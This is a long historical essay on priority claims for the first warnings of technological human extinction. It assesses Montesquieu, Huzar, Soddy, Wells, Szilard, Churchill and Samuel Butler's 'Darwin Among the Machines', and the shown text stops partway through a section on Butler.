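# Who warned first? Priority and independent discovery in the history of ideas about technological extinction

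## What does it mean to be the first to warn of technological extinction?

Technological extinction is the end of the human species through something people have made, rather than through an asteroid, a volcano or a natural plague. Writers on the subject disagree about who foresaw it first. Some name Eugène Huzar, a French lawyer who published a book on the dangers of science in 1855. Others name Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who wrote about the future of machines in 1863. Still others name I. J. Good, a British statistician whose claim to priority dates from 1959 or 1965, depending on which of his papers is cited.

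Being the first to warn of technological extinction can mean three things. It can mean being the first to have the thought, which nobody can establish because most thoughts leave no trace. A historian who makes this claim can only mean that no earlier record has been found. It can also mean being the first to put the thought into a text that historians can date, which is what people usually mean by priority. Evidence can support or overturn a claim of this kind. Finally, it can mean being the first to reach the people who later worked on the problem, which depends on readers as much as on the author.

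Someone can record an idea early without passing it on to others. In 1811, the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge imagined in a private notebook a planet that a comet had scorched and that went on turning with its cities empty, as the historian Thomas Moynihan relates in an essay for The Conversation. The notebook lets us date the thought, but Coleridge kept it to himself, so people who worried about extinction over the next few decades probably did not learn of it there.

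### What counts as a warning

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk", which researchers now use for dangers of this size. He sorted risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which is endurable if the victims can recover and terminal if they cannot. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a worldwide recession is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

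That wording leaves a gap. If machines built on Earth replaced people and thrived, intelligent life from Earth would survive, so a reader could argue that no existential catastrophe had occurred. Later definitions refer to humanity instead. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, wrote of risks to the entire future of humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* gives alongside the 2002 one, writes of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is therefore best understood as one that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential, which includes a lasting takeover by machines.

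Bostrom dated the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, because some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counted it as a risk because people have to decide by the probabilities they can assign with the knowledge they have. The same rule is sensible for warnings. An author who got the chemistry wrong may still have warned, provided the danger was credible at the time. If Bostrom's date is right, everyone who wrote earlier was forecasting, because no technology of their day could have ended humanity.

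An author can mention the danger of technological extinction without warning of it. A text must meet four conditions to count as a warning.

1. The author names a technological cause. A comet will not do, and neither will a disease that nobody made.
2. The outcome is the end of humanity, or its permanent loss of control over its own future. Ruined cities and terrible wars fall short. Bostrom classed even a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade as endurable.
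3. The author gives some mechanism, a route from the technology to the end, however crude.
4. The author asserts a real possibility, and does more than entertain one for the sake of a story, a joke or a thought experiment.

A newspaper article from 1816 shows why the criteria must include the cause. After the eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia disrupted the weather across half the world, a journalist listed ways humanity might perish, among them a freezing planet, rising oceans and a general fire. According to The Conversation, the journalist added that the probability of such a disaster was "daily increasing". The article asserts a growing risk of human extinction and gives mechanisms for it, but they are all natural, so it is not a warning of technological extinction.

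Fiction usually fails a different criterion. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *Le Dernier Homme* (*The Last Man*, 1805) follows the last couple able to have children on a worn-out, barren Earth. God sends Adam to persuade the man to give the woman up, so that the human race can end and the dead can rise. Humanity does end, and sterility is a mechanism of sorts, but the cause is the world's old age, and the end is part of a divine plan that includes resurrection.

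Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) comes closer to a warning of technological extinction. A plague spreads late in the twenty-first century and leaves one man alive, and there is no heaven for the dead. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, calls it the first proper depiction of a catastrophe after which the rest of nature carries on. But nobody in the novel makes the plague, so the book cannot be a warning about technology.

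Shelley had come closer eight years before, in *Frankenstein* (1818). In his laboratory, Victor Frankenstein destroys the half-finished mate he is building for his creature because he fears that the pair would breed and that their descendants would threaten the existence of the human species. But Shelley does not present the fear as her own. The preface to the first edition, which Percy Shelley wrote in her name, denies "the remotest degree of serious faith" in the idea of making such a being. A preface like this, or a letter or lecture in which the author speaks directly, is better evidence of an author's beliefs than inference from the plot.

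### When extinction became thinkable

The conditions assume that a writer already had the idea of extinction. Moynihan argues that this idea "did not, and could not, exist until a few centuries ago". Many religions foretell the end of the world, but he considers apocalypse and extinction close to opposites. "Apocalypse" comes from a word for unveiling. A religious end has an author and a purpose, and minds of some kind survive it, in heaven or in a world made new. In extinction, people vanish, perhaps by accident, nothing is revealed to anyone, and the universe goes on without them.

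On his account, people failed to imagine this because they were convinced that nothing of value could be lost for good. Plato wrote of cataclysms that had wiped out earlier peoples, but he saw them as part of an endless cycle. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, but held that time makes good every loss. When seventeenth-century astronomers showed that the Earth was one planet among many, the discovery at first strengthened the old confidence, because most educated people assumed that the other planets had inhabitants much like us. Extinction on one world would then be a local misfortune. According to The Conversation, someone at a dinner in the 1760s asked the philosopher Denis Diderot whether humans would die out. Diderot said yes, but added that after several million years the biped called man would evolve again.

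Between about 1750 and 1810, several lines of evidence weakened the belief that nothing could be permanently lost from the universe. Naturalists found bones of animals that no longer lived anywhere, and by 1800 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. In 1802, astronomers proposed that the asteroids were the remains of a planet, which would mean that a whole world could be permanently lost. The French philosopher Baron d'Holbach had already mocked the belief in humanlike beings on other planets, and in the 1770s he wrote that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would irreversibly disappear with it.

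"Could not exist" is stronger than the evidence allows. Moynihan's own timeline includes William of Ockham and other medieval theologians who reasoned about a possible world with no human minds. They could conceive of such a world but could not believe that God would ever let it come about. The thesis also rests on the absence of earlier texts, and one could still be found. The examples give good support to the more careful claim that hardly anyone before the middle of the eighteenth century treated the permanent disappearance of humanity as something that might really happen.

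This limits how early a warning can be. A preacher of 1600 might have cursed gunpowder and foretold the end of the age, but he would have meant God's judgement, not extinction. Anyone who proposes a warning from before about 1750 therefore has to show that its author meant extinction, which a grim tone doesn't prove. The limit is looser for warnings about loss of control, because a person can fear that something cleverer will push humanity aside without imagining an empty universe. The Conversation reports that Immanuel Kant worried in the 1790s about an offshoot of humanity doing this, though he had in mind a biological descendant, not a machine.

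Within these bounds, Moynihan's own candidate is the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky. In an 1844 story written against Thomas Malthus's theory of population, Odoevsky imagined a crowded and exhausted humanity that blows itself up on purpose. In his essay for The Conversation, Moynihan calls him the first author to propose that humanity might destroy itself with its own technology. He may have been, but the people in the story die of despair, with explosives as the means, and as with *Frankenstein*, it is unclear whether Odoevsky was asserting a danger or writing a dark fable. If the story counts as a warning, he precedes Huzar by eleven years, though a strict reading would exclude it.

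According to Moynihan's timeline, after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, many readers took evolution to promise steady improvement, and the fear of extinction gave way to a fear of degeneration. This bears on who got a hearing, because people who warned of extinction around then were writing for a public whose worries had begun to shift.

### Why people fight over priority

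In a 1957 address, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why so many scientists had fought over who was first, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. He thought vanity was an inadequate explanation, because modest people fought too, and because friends, followers and uninvolved colleagues often pressed a claim harder than the discoverer did. He traced the disputes to the institution of science. Scientists are expected to produce original work, but once they publish a result anyone may use it, and the only property they keep in it is recognition for the discovery. Losing the credit means losing the whole reward, so a dispute over dates feels to them like a dispute over theft. Scientists are also expected to be humble, which is why many of them were ashamed of caring so much.

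Merton's account only partly fits warnings. Huzar and Butler wrote outside any institution that rewarded being the first to warn, and neither had a rival to dispute priority with. Much later admirers press their claims for them, and Merton's remark about followers describes these admirers rather well.

Merton also studied independent discoveries, or multiples, in which two or more people reach an idea without learning it from one another. *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961) argues that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries with a single author are the ones that need explaining. In a passage quoted in *Merton's sociology of science* (2009), he held that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are looking at the problem. Some multiples are nearly simultaneous,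 while in others someone independently repeats a discovery that an unknown predecessor made years earlier. The theory of multiples is itself a multiple. *Classics in Historiography of Science* points out that Merton acknowledged many people had made the argument before him and traced its ingredients back to Francis Bacon.

If he was right, similarity between two warnings is weak evidence that one borrowed from the other. Once steam engines and factories were common, several people could have drawn the same frightening conclusion from them without reading each other. How common multiples are is a contested statistical question.

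*Classics in Historiography of Science* summarises Merton's view that multiple independent discoveries serve science by helping to confirm that a discovery is true. This applies poorly to warnings of extinction. Two chemists who isolate the same gas have checked each other's work, but two essayists who foresee the end of humanity have not tested the prediction and may simply share the anxieties of their decade.

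### Invented precursors

Calling two ideas a multiple presupposes that they are the same. The historian Quentin Skinner thought his colleagues assumed this far too quickly. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, Skinner (1969) attacked the habit of taking a modern doctrine, searching old books for passages that resemble it, and crediting their writers with foresight. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer who, following Aristotle, made some remarks about the executive role of a ruler. Modern scholars debated whether Marsilius should be credited with founding the doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner found the debate meaningless because the doctrine grew out of an argument about the fall of the Roman Republic that began some two centuries after Marsilius died, so Marsilius cannot have meant to contribute to it.

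Asard, in *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*, sets out the "mythologies" into which Skinner divided such errors. Two of them matter for warnings. In the mythology of prolepsis, a historian describes what a work later came to signify as if the author had intended it. In the mythology of parochialism, a historian mistakes a chance resemblance between two texts for influence. To establish influence, Skinner required a genuine similarity, no other source from which the later writer could have taken the idea, and little likelihood of coincidence. He thought that the supposed influence of Hobbes on Locke failed this test.

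Many claims of priority in the history of ideas about extinction are anachronistic. The Conversation, for example, describes *Frankenstein* as "perhaps the first book on synthetic biology", but Mary Shelley cannot have been trying to write about a field that did not exist until long after her death.

Skinner's own method offers a fair reply. He took from the philosopher J. L. Austin the point that saying something is also doing something, such as promising, ordering or warning, and he wanted historians to recover what an author was doing with the words. Whether Huzar issued a warning in 1855 is a question of this kind. Huzar could have recognised the warning as his own act, whereas Shelley could not have recognised a warning about synthetic biology as hers.

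Lamb goes further in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, arguing that some authors intend their arguments to reach beyond their own circumstances, and that where this intention is clear, a reader who takes them that way is reading them correctly. Lamb has abstract political philosophy in mind, but a warning about the distant future must be among the clearest cases of a text meant to reach beyond the people alive when it was written. Asard's account also allows a milder claim, that one may legitimately call Locke a founder of liberalism as long as one does not suppose that he intended to found it.

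The word "precursor" can be kept on the same terms, for an earlier author whose text resembles a later idea in hindsight, whether or not the text had any influence. The test for a warning is stricter and depends on what the author could have meant when writing. Skinner's objection is a good reason to distinguish precursors from authors who warned. It also explains why the conditions for a warning concern what an author asserted, not how modern the prose sounds.

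### Earliest and latest possible dates

All of this assumes that we know when a text was written, and for some of the most interesting texts nobody does. Historians then work with two limits. The earliest possible date (*terminus post quem*) usually comes from the most recent event the text mentions. The latest possible date (*terminus ante quem*) comes from the first record of someone printing, quoting, receiving or cataloguing it.

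Bostrom's paper on existential risk is a convenient example of dating a text from its contents, because the estimate can be checked. He discusses an Australian experiment that accidentally produced a lethal mousepox virus, and remarks on how quickly the result appeared in the open literature. The Australian team published in early 2001, and the Oxford record for Bostrom (2002), *Existential risks*, gives 1 March 2002 as the paper's publication date, so he wrote the passage in the little over a year between those dates. This fits a note on his website's copy, Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, which dates the first version to 2001.

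Strictly, the mousepox result dates only the passage that mentions it, since Bostrom could have added that passage to an older draft. The limits also don't show when he had the idea. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, an undated notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, he described the paper as an expanded version of a talk he had given at one of the institute's recent gatherings. He had presumably been thinking about the idea for some time before the talk.

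## Who first warned that science and industry could end humanity?

The oldest serious candidate is the French writer Montesquieu, whose *Persian Letters* (1721) is a novel told through the letters of Persians travelling in Europe. In a letter with the fictional date of 1717, a traveller named Rhedi tells his friend Usbek that he doubts whether the sciences do enough good to make up for their daily misuse. He has heard that bombs took away the liberty of the peoples of Europe. Because townsmen would have surrendered at the first bomb, princes had an excuse to keep standing armies, which they then used to oppress their subjects. Rhedi adds that since the invention of gunpowder no fortress can hold out, and nobody has a refuge from injustice. He fears that someone will eventually discover a quicker way "to make men perish, to destroy whole peoples and nations".

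The letter is number CVI in Montesquieu's *Lettres persanes, tome II*, an 1873 edition, and CV in some others. Rhedi fears the destruction of nations rather than of the whole species. His phrase *faire périr les hommes* can mean killing people in general, but he goes straight on to peoples and *nations entières*. A few paragraphs later he uses *nations entières* again for the peoples of the Americas who had perished after Europeans reached them. In his account, then, whole nations had already been destroyed while the rest of the world carried on. Usbek doesn't take him to mean more than this, since he restates the fear as one of a crueller method of destruction.

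Usbek replies that if anyone made such a deadly invention, the law of nations would soon prohibit it and every country would agree to suppress it, because princes go to war to gain subjects and have no use for empty land. Montesquieu wrote both sides of the exchange, so it is hard to say that he was asserting the danger himself. The passage names a technological cause, but the outcome it describes falls short of the end of humanity.

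Montesquieu wrote about the end of humanity elsewhere in the novel. Moynihan, in *The Classification of Humankind, and the Birth of Population Science*, quotes a passage claiming that the world's population has been shrinking since antiquity and that, if the trend continues, the Earth will be an uninhabited desert within ten centuries. The claim was wrong, but it makes Montesquieu one of the few writers before 1750 to treat the disappearance of humanity as something that might happen. However, he didn't connect this decline in population to the invention he had imagined that destroys nations.

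### Local dangers, 1800 to 1850

*Beck Back in the 19th Century* (Fressoz 2007) describes several disputes in which French doctors, landowners and politicians argued about new technologies early in the nineteenth century, in terms that now sound familiar. When vaccination against smallpox began in France in 1800, opponents objected that nobody knew how cowpox would affect the human constitution in the long run. One doctor, Marcus Herz, wanted vaccinators to stop for eight or ten years and observe the people they had already treated. They might then vaccinate another 100,000, and should make the practice universal only if it still looked safe after a generation. Another doctor feared that impure vaccine would pass hereditary diseases on to later generations.

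In the 1820s Parisians fought over a gasometer, a storage tank for lighting gas, ten times the size of the largest in London. Members of the Academy of Sciences conceded that an explosion would be a disaster for the neighbourhood but called it practically impossible. Opponents replied that the risk was unknown and that no insurance company would cover it. They asked the government whether it wanted such a disaster on its conscience. In 1836 the astronomer François Arago told the National Assembly that it might one day regret letting landowners clear forests freely, and he asked his listeners to notice the word "might".

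All of these people were speaking in earnest about a technology or an industry, and they could explain how it would cause harm. They feared the loss of a city, a ruined climate or a sicklier population. The socialist Charles Fourier went further and wrote about the deterioration of the planet itself. Fustec (2020), in *Détérioration Matérielle de la Planète*, dates Fourier's manuscripts on this to between 1820 and 1823, though his followers printed them only in 1847, after his death. Deterioration falls short of human extinction, so Fourier is not an obvious rival for priority. He matters more as a source, because Fressoz reports that Eugène Huzar had read the essay.

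### Huzar's argument

Huzar was a Parisian lawyer who attended scientific lectures. By his own account, he was at one on compressing gases when the apparatus burst and killed the demonstrator, and he left the hall thinking about the end of the world. He published *La Fin du monde par la science* (*The End of the World through Science*) in April 1855 and a longer sequel, *L'Arbre de la science* (*The Tree of Science*), in 1857.

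Huzar's argument starts from his view of the Earth as a single, finely balanced system. He often compared it to a living body, with deforestation as baldness and mines as aneurysms. He answered the objection that human activity was only a scratch on healthy skin by saying that people sometimes die of scratches. He thought primitive man could reasonably believe that the Earth was infinite and that he was too weak to disturb it, but that science had since given humanity unlimited power over a very limited planet.

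Huzar then claimed that this power would grow faster and faster, because science produces new industries and industry produces new phenomena for scientists to observe. He didn't regret this. He called himself an enemy only of "blind progress", and he looked forward to a united humanity that spoke one language, French.

Huzar argued that foresight would not keep up with science, because experimenters learn by trying something and seeing what happens, and so discover the consequences only afterwards. He called this *science impresciente*, science without foreknowledge. His best evidence came from the railways. After the first French railway disaster, on the line between Paris and Versailles in 1842, scientists argued at length about why a new axle of good iron had snapped, and the experts at the trial contradicted each other so badly that the court could convict no one. Huzar wrote that accidents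 used to kill people one at a time, and that science had made death collective.

Huzar concluded that if power grows without limit and foresight doesn't, people will sooner or later do something that wrecks the whole system. He gave no calculation, but a simple one illustrates his argument. If each year carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unforeseen and fatal mistake, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving five thousand is less than one per cent. Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes disaster almost certain over a long enough time. The argument fails only if people can reduce the yearly risk towards zero quickly enough, which Huzar thought experimental science could never do.

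Huzar listed several ways humanity might end. He predicted that within a century or two, railways, steamships and factories would have released billions of tons of carbon dioxide, with no forests left to absorb it. In the passage Fressoz quotes, Huzar says only that this could "trouble a little the world's harmony". But the historian Ben Stemper writes in *A Degrowth Theorist in the Nineteenth Century?*, an essay for NiCHE, a Canadian network of environmental historians, that Huzar expected the air to become unbreathable in the end. That is a different danger from global warming, and John Tyndall did not measure how strongly carbon dioxide absorbs heat until 1859. Huzar also wondered whether mining coal might shift the planet's centre of gravity and tilt its axis, and whether canals between oceans might disturb the currents and cause terrible floods. The cause he favoured was a future chemical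 that could set fire to water, burn the oceans and destroy organic life.

Scientists told Huzar that these fears were unfounded. He answered that on matters of this scale they should have to prove an innovation harmless before anyone went ahead with it. To enforce the rule he proposed an *édilité planétaire*, a planetary board of scientists nominated by their fellow citizens. Scientists would need its permission for important experiments, and nations would need it to clear forests, extract coal or cut through an isthmus. The board would sit in a major city, and a telegraph network would keep it informed of every important undertaking. Huzar accepted that this would limit national sovereignty. He also called for a new science to study the laws of the Earth's equilibrium, to give the board a basis for its decisions.

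Huzar did not think the board would save anyone. Its members would rely on the same experimental science as everyone else and would share its blindness, so they could only put off the end. Stemper quotes his description of the board as a "palliative measure". Huzar thought a real escape would require a new kind of knowledge, which he called prescience or intuition. He promised to explain it in a third book, *L'Arbre de vie* (*The Tree of Life*), but never published it. Stemper suspects that he shied away because the honest conclusion would have been an end to growth, and notes that by 1870 Huzar had made a small fortune from the kind of project he had denounced, including the Suez Canal. But Huzar may simply not have known what to write.

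### What weakens Huzar's claim

Of the candidates up to 1855, Huzar comes closest to a warning in the full sense. He names a technological cause, explains how it would work and speaks in his own voice in a work of argument. The difficulty is the outcome he predicted, because he thought such a catastrophe had happened before.

He noticed that many religions tell of a fall brought on by human pride, and he inferred that they all remembered a real global disaster caused by science. According to a mocking review of his first book in Charles Dickens's weekly *Household Words* (April 1856, now on Dickens Journals Online), he believed that Adam, Prometheus and Brahma were the great men of an earlier civilisation that took science too far and perished. In his account, a new cycle of humanity began among the ruins, ours will end in the same way, and the cycles will continue forever. This inference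 is weak, because peoples can share a story by borrowing it, or because pride is a common failing.

Huzar's belief in cycles also damages his claim to priority. If humanity always comes back, its end is not permanent, and Huzar would be closer to Plato, who described recurring cataclysms, than to anyone who worries about an empty universe. But Huzar expected everyone alive to die and organic life to perish with them, which is extinction by any ordinary standard, even if he believed that a new humanity would follow. His argument about a finite planet and unlimited power reaches the same conclusion without the cycles.

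Most of what modern readers admire in Huzar dates from his 1857 book rather than the one of 1855. Fressoz cites the 1857 book for the prediction about carbon dioxide, the burden of proof, the finite Earth and the planetary board, and the 1855 book mainly for the acceleration of progress and Huzar's remarks about being misunderstood. The reviewer in *Household Words*, who had only the 1855 book to go on, complained that Huzar seemed to have only a vague idea of what the catastrophe would be. That was not quite fair. A later notice in *All the Year Round*, which Dickens founded in 1859 and whose text is also on Dickens Journals Online, gives the 1855 title and quotes Huzar on an ocean full of phosphorescent fires and oily beds, which some chemical that burns in water might one day set alight. So Huzar probably had a mechanism in print by 1855, unless he added the passage to a later edition.

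His chemistry was wrong, but a writer in 1855 had no good way to rule out a substance that burned the sea. The fear closely resembles the one physicists had before the first atomic bomb test, though nothing connects the two.

The reviewer in *Household Words* also challenged Huzar's central argument. Huzar had listed scientists who died in their own experiments, and he claimed that balloonists always met with disaster after their fortieth or fiftieth ascent. In the closing part of the notice on Dickens Journals Online, the reviewer answers that the British balloonist Mr Green had made some five hundred ascents, and that the victims died because they knew too little rather than too much. Huzar would have agreed that they were ignorant, but he denied that such ignorance could be overcome in time.

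The history of steam boilers supports the reviewer. Boilers exploded for decades for reasons that baffled engineers, and the French authorities responded by registering every boiler, inspecting it each year and investigating each explosion in detail. People can learn from accidents like these as long as enough of them survive. Huzar's argument therefore depends on some technologies having a first great failure that would leave too few survivors to learn from it. Bostrom made the same point in his 2002 paper, writing that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, but he did not mention Huzar.

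### Was Huzar forgotten?

Huzar presented himself as a prophet ahead of his time. He wrote that he was resigned to not being understood and that his book was not for his own century. Modern readers often believe this because they had not heard of him before.

Huzar's contemporaries knew his work. He published his first book a month before the Universal Exhibition opened in Paris, where five million visitors came to admire machines, and the timing helped. Fressoz finds that every major periodical reviewed the book, most reviewers praised it highly, and it went through three editions by 1865. The poet Alphonse de Lamartine was accused of plagiarising from it the idea that Eden had been an advanced civilisation. A Jesuit preacher, Joseph Félix, drew on it for sermons at Notre-Dame about progress without Christian morals. The sequel also did well, and one critic called it a book "of capital interest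 for humanity".

Stemper agrees that Huzar was "no misunderstood prophet" and says that most reviewers received his work well. His account is not fully independent, because his note refers the reader to Fressoz's introduction to the reissued book. The two London notices are separate evidence that Huzar was also known in England, and that some of the attention he received was ridicule. *All the Year Round* listed him among cranks who had fixed dates for Antichrist, and imagined a careless chemist who sets the Thames alight and roasts every living thing.

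Yet Fressoz is also right to call Huzar "completely though unjustly forgotten". Huzar reached a large public in the 1850s and 1860s, but later historians overlooked him. His influence in between is hard to trace. Fressoz suggested in 2007 that two works by Jules Verne, *Sans dessus dessous*, about a plan to tilt the Earth's axis, and *L'Éternel Adam*, about lost civilisations that rise and fall, "could well be" part of Huzar's legacy. Stemper, summarising Fressoz's later introduction, says more firmly that Huzar's work inspired *L'Éternel Adam*. The plots match Huzar's ideas closely, but Verne read widely and could have found the idea of lost civilisations in many other sources. Without a letter or note in which Verne mentions Huzar, the cautious wording of 2007 is better.

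Interest in Huzar began to revive with Fressoz's article, which disputed the sociologist Ulrich Beck's claim that modern societies had only recently begun to face global, man-made and uninsurable risks. Huzar was good evidence that people had worried about such risks in the age of steam. A year later a small French publisher issued a selection of his texts as Huzar (2008), *La fin du monde par la science*, with an introduction by Fressoz and an afterword by the philosopher Bruno Latour. In 2010 a special issue of the literary journal Romantisme, *Technologie* (2010), carried an article in which Fressoz credited Huzar with the "invention" of technological catastrophism.

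Huzar's is a rediscovery in the strict sense, because scholars already had the idea of global technological risk when they went back to him. That idea shaped what they found. Stemper calls him a theorist of "degrowth", the movement to shrink rich economies, though a "possibly inadvertent" one. The label fits badly, since Huzar wanted unlimited progress. Fressoz is more careful in the 2007 article, where he reads Huzar as a critic of the disputes of the 1850s over railways, vaccines and forests, and not as a prophet of the twentieth century. On that reading, Huzar was less isolated than he looks. Others had already raised these fears separately, and he combined them and extended them to the whole Earth.

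### From Soddy to Wells to Szilard

Half a century after Huzar, physicists found an energy source that made the destruction of the world easier to imagine. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculated that a radioactive change releases at least twenty thousand times as much energy as any chemical reaction, and perhaps a million times as much. Rutherford playfully suggested that the right detonator might start a wave of disintegration through all matter and make the world vanish in smoke, according to a letter that the scientist William Whetham wrote to him that July.

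Soddy was more serious. In a lecture to British military engineers in 1904, he said that whoever controlled this store of energy would have a weapon with which he "could destroy the earth if he chose". He then took most of this warning back, arguing that since we exist, no such release can ever have happened, and that this was the best assurance that none ever would. This reasoning is bad because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had blown up, so our existence is very little evidence of how likely that was.

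Soddy's popular book *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909) is mostly hopeful. He imagined that a people who could transmute matter would turn deserts and frozen poles into gardens. But near the end he speculated that a forgotten race had once mastered this power, that a single mistake had thrown the world back under the rule of nature, and that the story of the Fall of Man might be a memory of that disaster.

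Soddy's idea is remarkably like Huzar's, and both men treat the story of the forbidden fruit as a record of the same kind of accident. Still, independent discovery is the better explanation unless someone finds evidence that Soddy had read Huzar. Soddy does not name him, and any educated European knew Genesis, so two people alarmed by the science of their day could each have arrived at this thought alone.

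The link between Soddy and the novelist H. G. Wells is well documented. Wells published *The World Set Free* in 1914 and dedicated it to Soddy's book, writing that the story "owes long passages to the eleventh chapter". In the novel, a scientist learns in 1933 how to release the energy of atoms. Industry changes completely, and in the 1950s a world war breaks out in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" that keep exploding for weeks and leave the great cities uninhabitable. The survivors set up a world government. The book falls short of a warning of extinction, because humanity survives the war and is better off for it.

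H. G. Wells's novel also influenced the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. In recollections recorded late in life, Szilard said he read it in Berlin in 1932 and was greatly impressed, but took it for fiction and did not start thinking about whether such things could happen. In London in September 1933, he read a newspaper report in which Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Irritated, he kept thinking about it, and while crossing a street he realised that an element that released two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934. He explained that he knew what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells", and he later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

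Memories recorded some 27 years after the event deserve caution, particularly when they make a good story. But in a letter of March 1934, Szilard sent the industrialist Hugo Hirst pages from the novel and remarked that writers might turn out to be better forecasters than scientists. The letter shows that he knew the book by then and connected it with his own work, though it can't confirm that he had read it as early as 1932.

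Wells's novel gave Szilard a picture of what would follow if someone found a chain reaction, and this affected what he did with his discovery. He did not get the chain reaction itself from the novel, which has no workable physics in it.

### Churchill in 1924

Winston Churchill published an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" in the *Pall Mall Magazine* in September 1924. He imagined that in the next war, pilotless aircraft guided by wireless would carry explosives to their targets, and scientists would breed diseases to use against crops, cattle and people. He asked whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might one day "blast a township at a stroke". He wrote that mankind had, for the first time, the tools to "accomplish its own extermination".

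This meets every test of a warning. Churchill names the technologies, outlines how they would kill, speaks in his own voice and refers to the whole human species. His warning came 31 years before the manifesto on nuclear weapons that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein signed, and it reached many readers, since he reprinted it in his collection *Thoughts and Adventures* in 1932.

Churchill may have taken the bomb from Wells, as many readers assume. He knew Wells personally, and in a 1931 article he claimed to have read all of Wells's books and to be able to pass an examination in them. But Churchill's essay mentions neither Wells nor atoms, only explosive energy far more intense than anything yet known. Wells's atomic bombs are spheres two feet across, so the orange-sized bomb, at least, seems to be Churchill's own idea.

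Frederick Lindemann, the professor of physics at Oxford, may also have been a source for Churchill's essay. In the spring of 1924 Churchill wrote to him to say that he was preparing an article on the future of war and wanted to talk it over. Lindemann could have told him about the energy in atoms, so Churchill need not have learned of it from Wells, and Lindemann may be the reason the essay sounds so confident. Wells probably influenced Churchill, who had read a great deal of his work, but nobody has found an acknowledgement from Churchill like the ones Wells gave Soddy and Szilard gave Wells.

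## Who first warned that machines could replace humanity, and did the early authors copy one another?

Soddy, Wells and Churchill imagined weapons that would kill people because somebody chose to use them. Other writers had already begun to imagine machines replacing humanity without anyone intending harm.

The oldest passage commonly quoted as a warning that machines could replace humanity appeared in 1847 in *The Primitive Expounder*, a religious magazine in Michigan. The magazine retold a story from the editor of the *Common School Advocate*, who had met a man showing a hand-cranked calculating machine near Cincinnati. The editor thought the machine would do schools "incalculable injury" because pupils would get their answers without thinking. The *Expounder* added that, for all anyone knew, better machines might find a way to remedy their own defects and then "grind out ideas beyond the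 ken of mortal mind".

The remark circulates second-hand, with a title and a year but no page number. The magazine certainly existed. A library catalogue lists it under its later title, *Expounder of primitive christianity*, with a fifth volume in 1848, and Access Genealogy's *Source Information* gives its run as 1843 to 1848, in Jackson and Ann Arbor, as an organ of the Universalist Church. The year 1847 therefore fits, and the passage ought to be in the fourth volume. The wording is uncertain until someone produces the page. It is also unclear who wrote the last sentence, because the punctuation in the copies doesn't show where the other editor's words end.

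Even if the quotation is exact, it is not a warning, because the writer describes no harm to people. The writer imagines machines that improve themselves and outthink people, which makes the remark a precursor of the idea of an intelligence explosion. It reads like a joke about a salesman's boast.

### Butler's letter to *The Press*

Samuel Butler read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand. In December 1862 he published a dialogue explaining the theory in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Darwin saw a copy and tried to get an English editor to reprint it, according to the notes in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). On 13 June 1863 *The Press* printed Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the editor signed "Cellarius".

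Butler argued that machines had advanced from the lever, which he took to be the ancestor of them all, to the machinery of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, while plants and animals had hardly changed. He proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, and that usefulness to people did for them what natural selection does for animals. People copy the designs that serve them and abandon the others, so machines improve from one generation to the next. His example was the small watch, which descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

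Butler then predicted that machines would succeed man as master of the Earth, and that people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected this to be a comfortable life, because machines would have no use for our flesh and would need us to build, feed and mend them, which would give them good reason to treat us kindly. He admitted that they might stop needing us if they could one day reproduce by themselves. He thought people would help bring this about, since nothing would please them more than "a fertile union between two steam engines".

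His tone changed at the end. He wrote that every day more people were spending their lives tending machines, and that it was only a question of time before machines held "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He called for war to the death, in which people would destroy every machine and return to humanity's primeval condition. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he argued, the reply would prove that people's servitude had begun and that they had accepted it.

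Butler names a technological cause and gives a mechanism in some detail. The outcome he describes is a permanent loss of control, which is enough, even though he says that people will continue to exist and even improve. We still need to check the fourth condition for a warning, that the author asserts a real possibility.

The letter itself gives grounds for doubt. If life under the machines would be as pleasant as Butler claims, war to the death is an odd response. The loss of supremacy could itself be the harm, however kind the new masters are, but Butler doesn't say so. His last step is a trap rather than an argument, because readers who agree that machines are dangerous and readers who call the remedy impossible both end up on his side. He finishes by presenting the subject "gratis" to the members of the Philosophical Society.

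### Was Butler joking?

Butler expanded the letter twice. In his 1901 *Preface to the Revised Edition* of *Erewhon*, he recalled that a longer version, "The Mechanical Creation", had appeared in a London paper, the *Reasoner*, on 1 July 1865. He enlarged it again for *Erewhon*, which he published anonymously in 1872. The novel describes a hidden country whose people long ago destroyed their machines, after a learned book persuaded them that machines would otherwise evolve to rule them.

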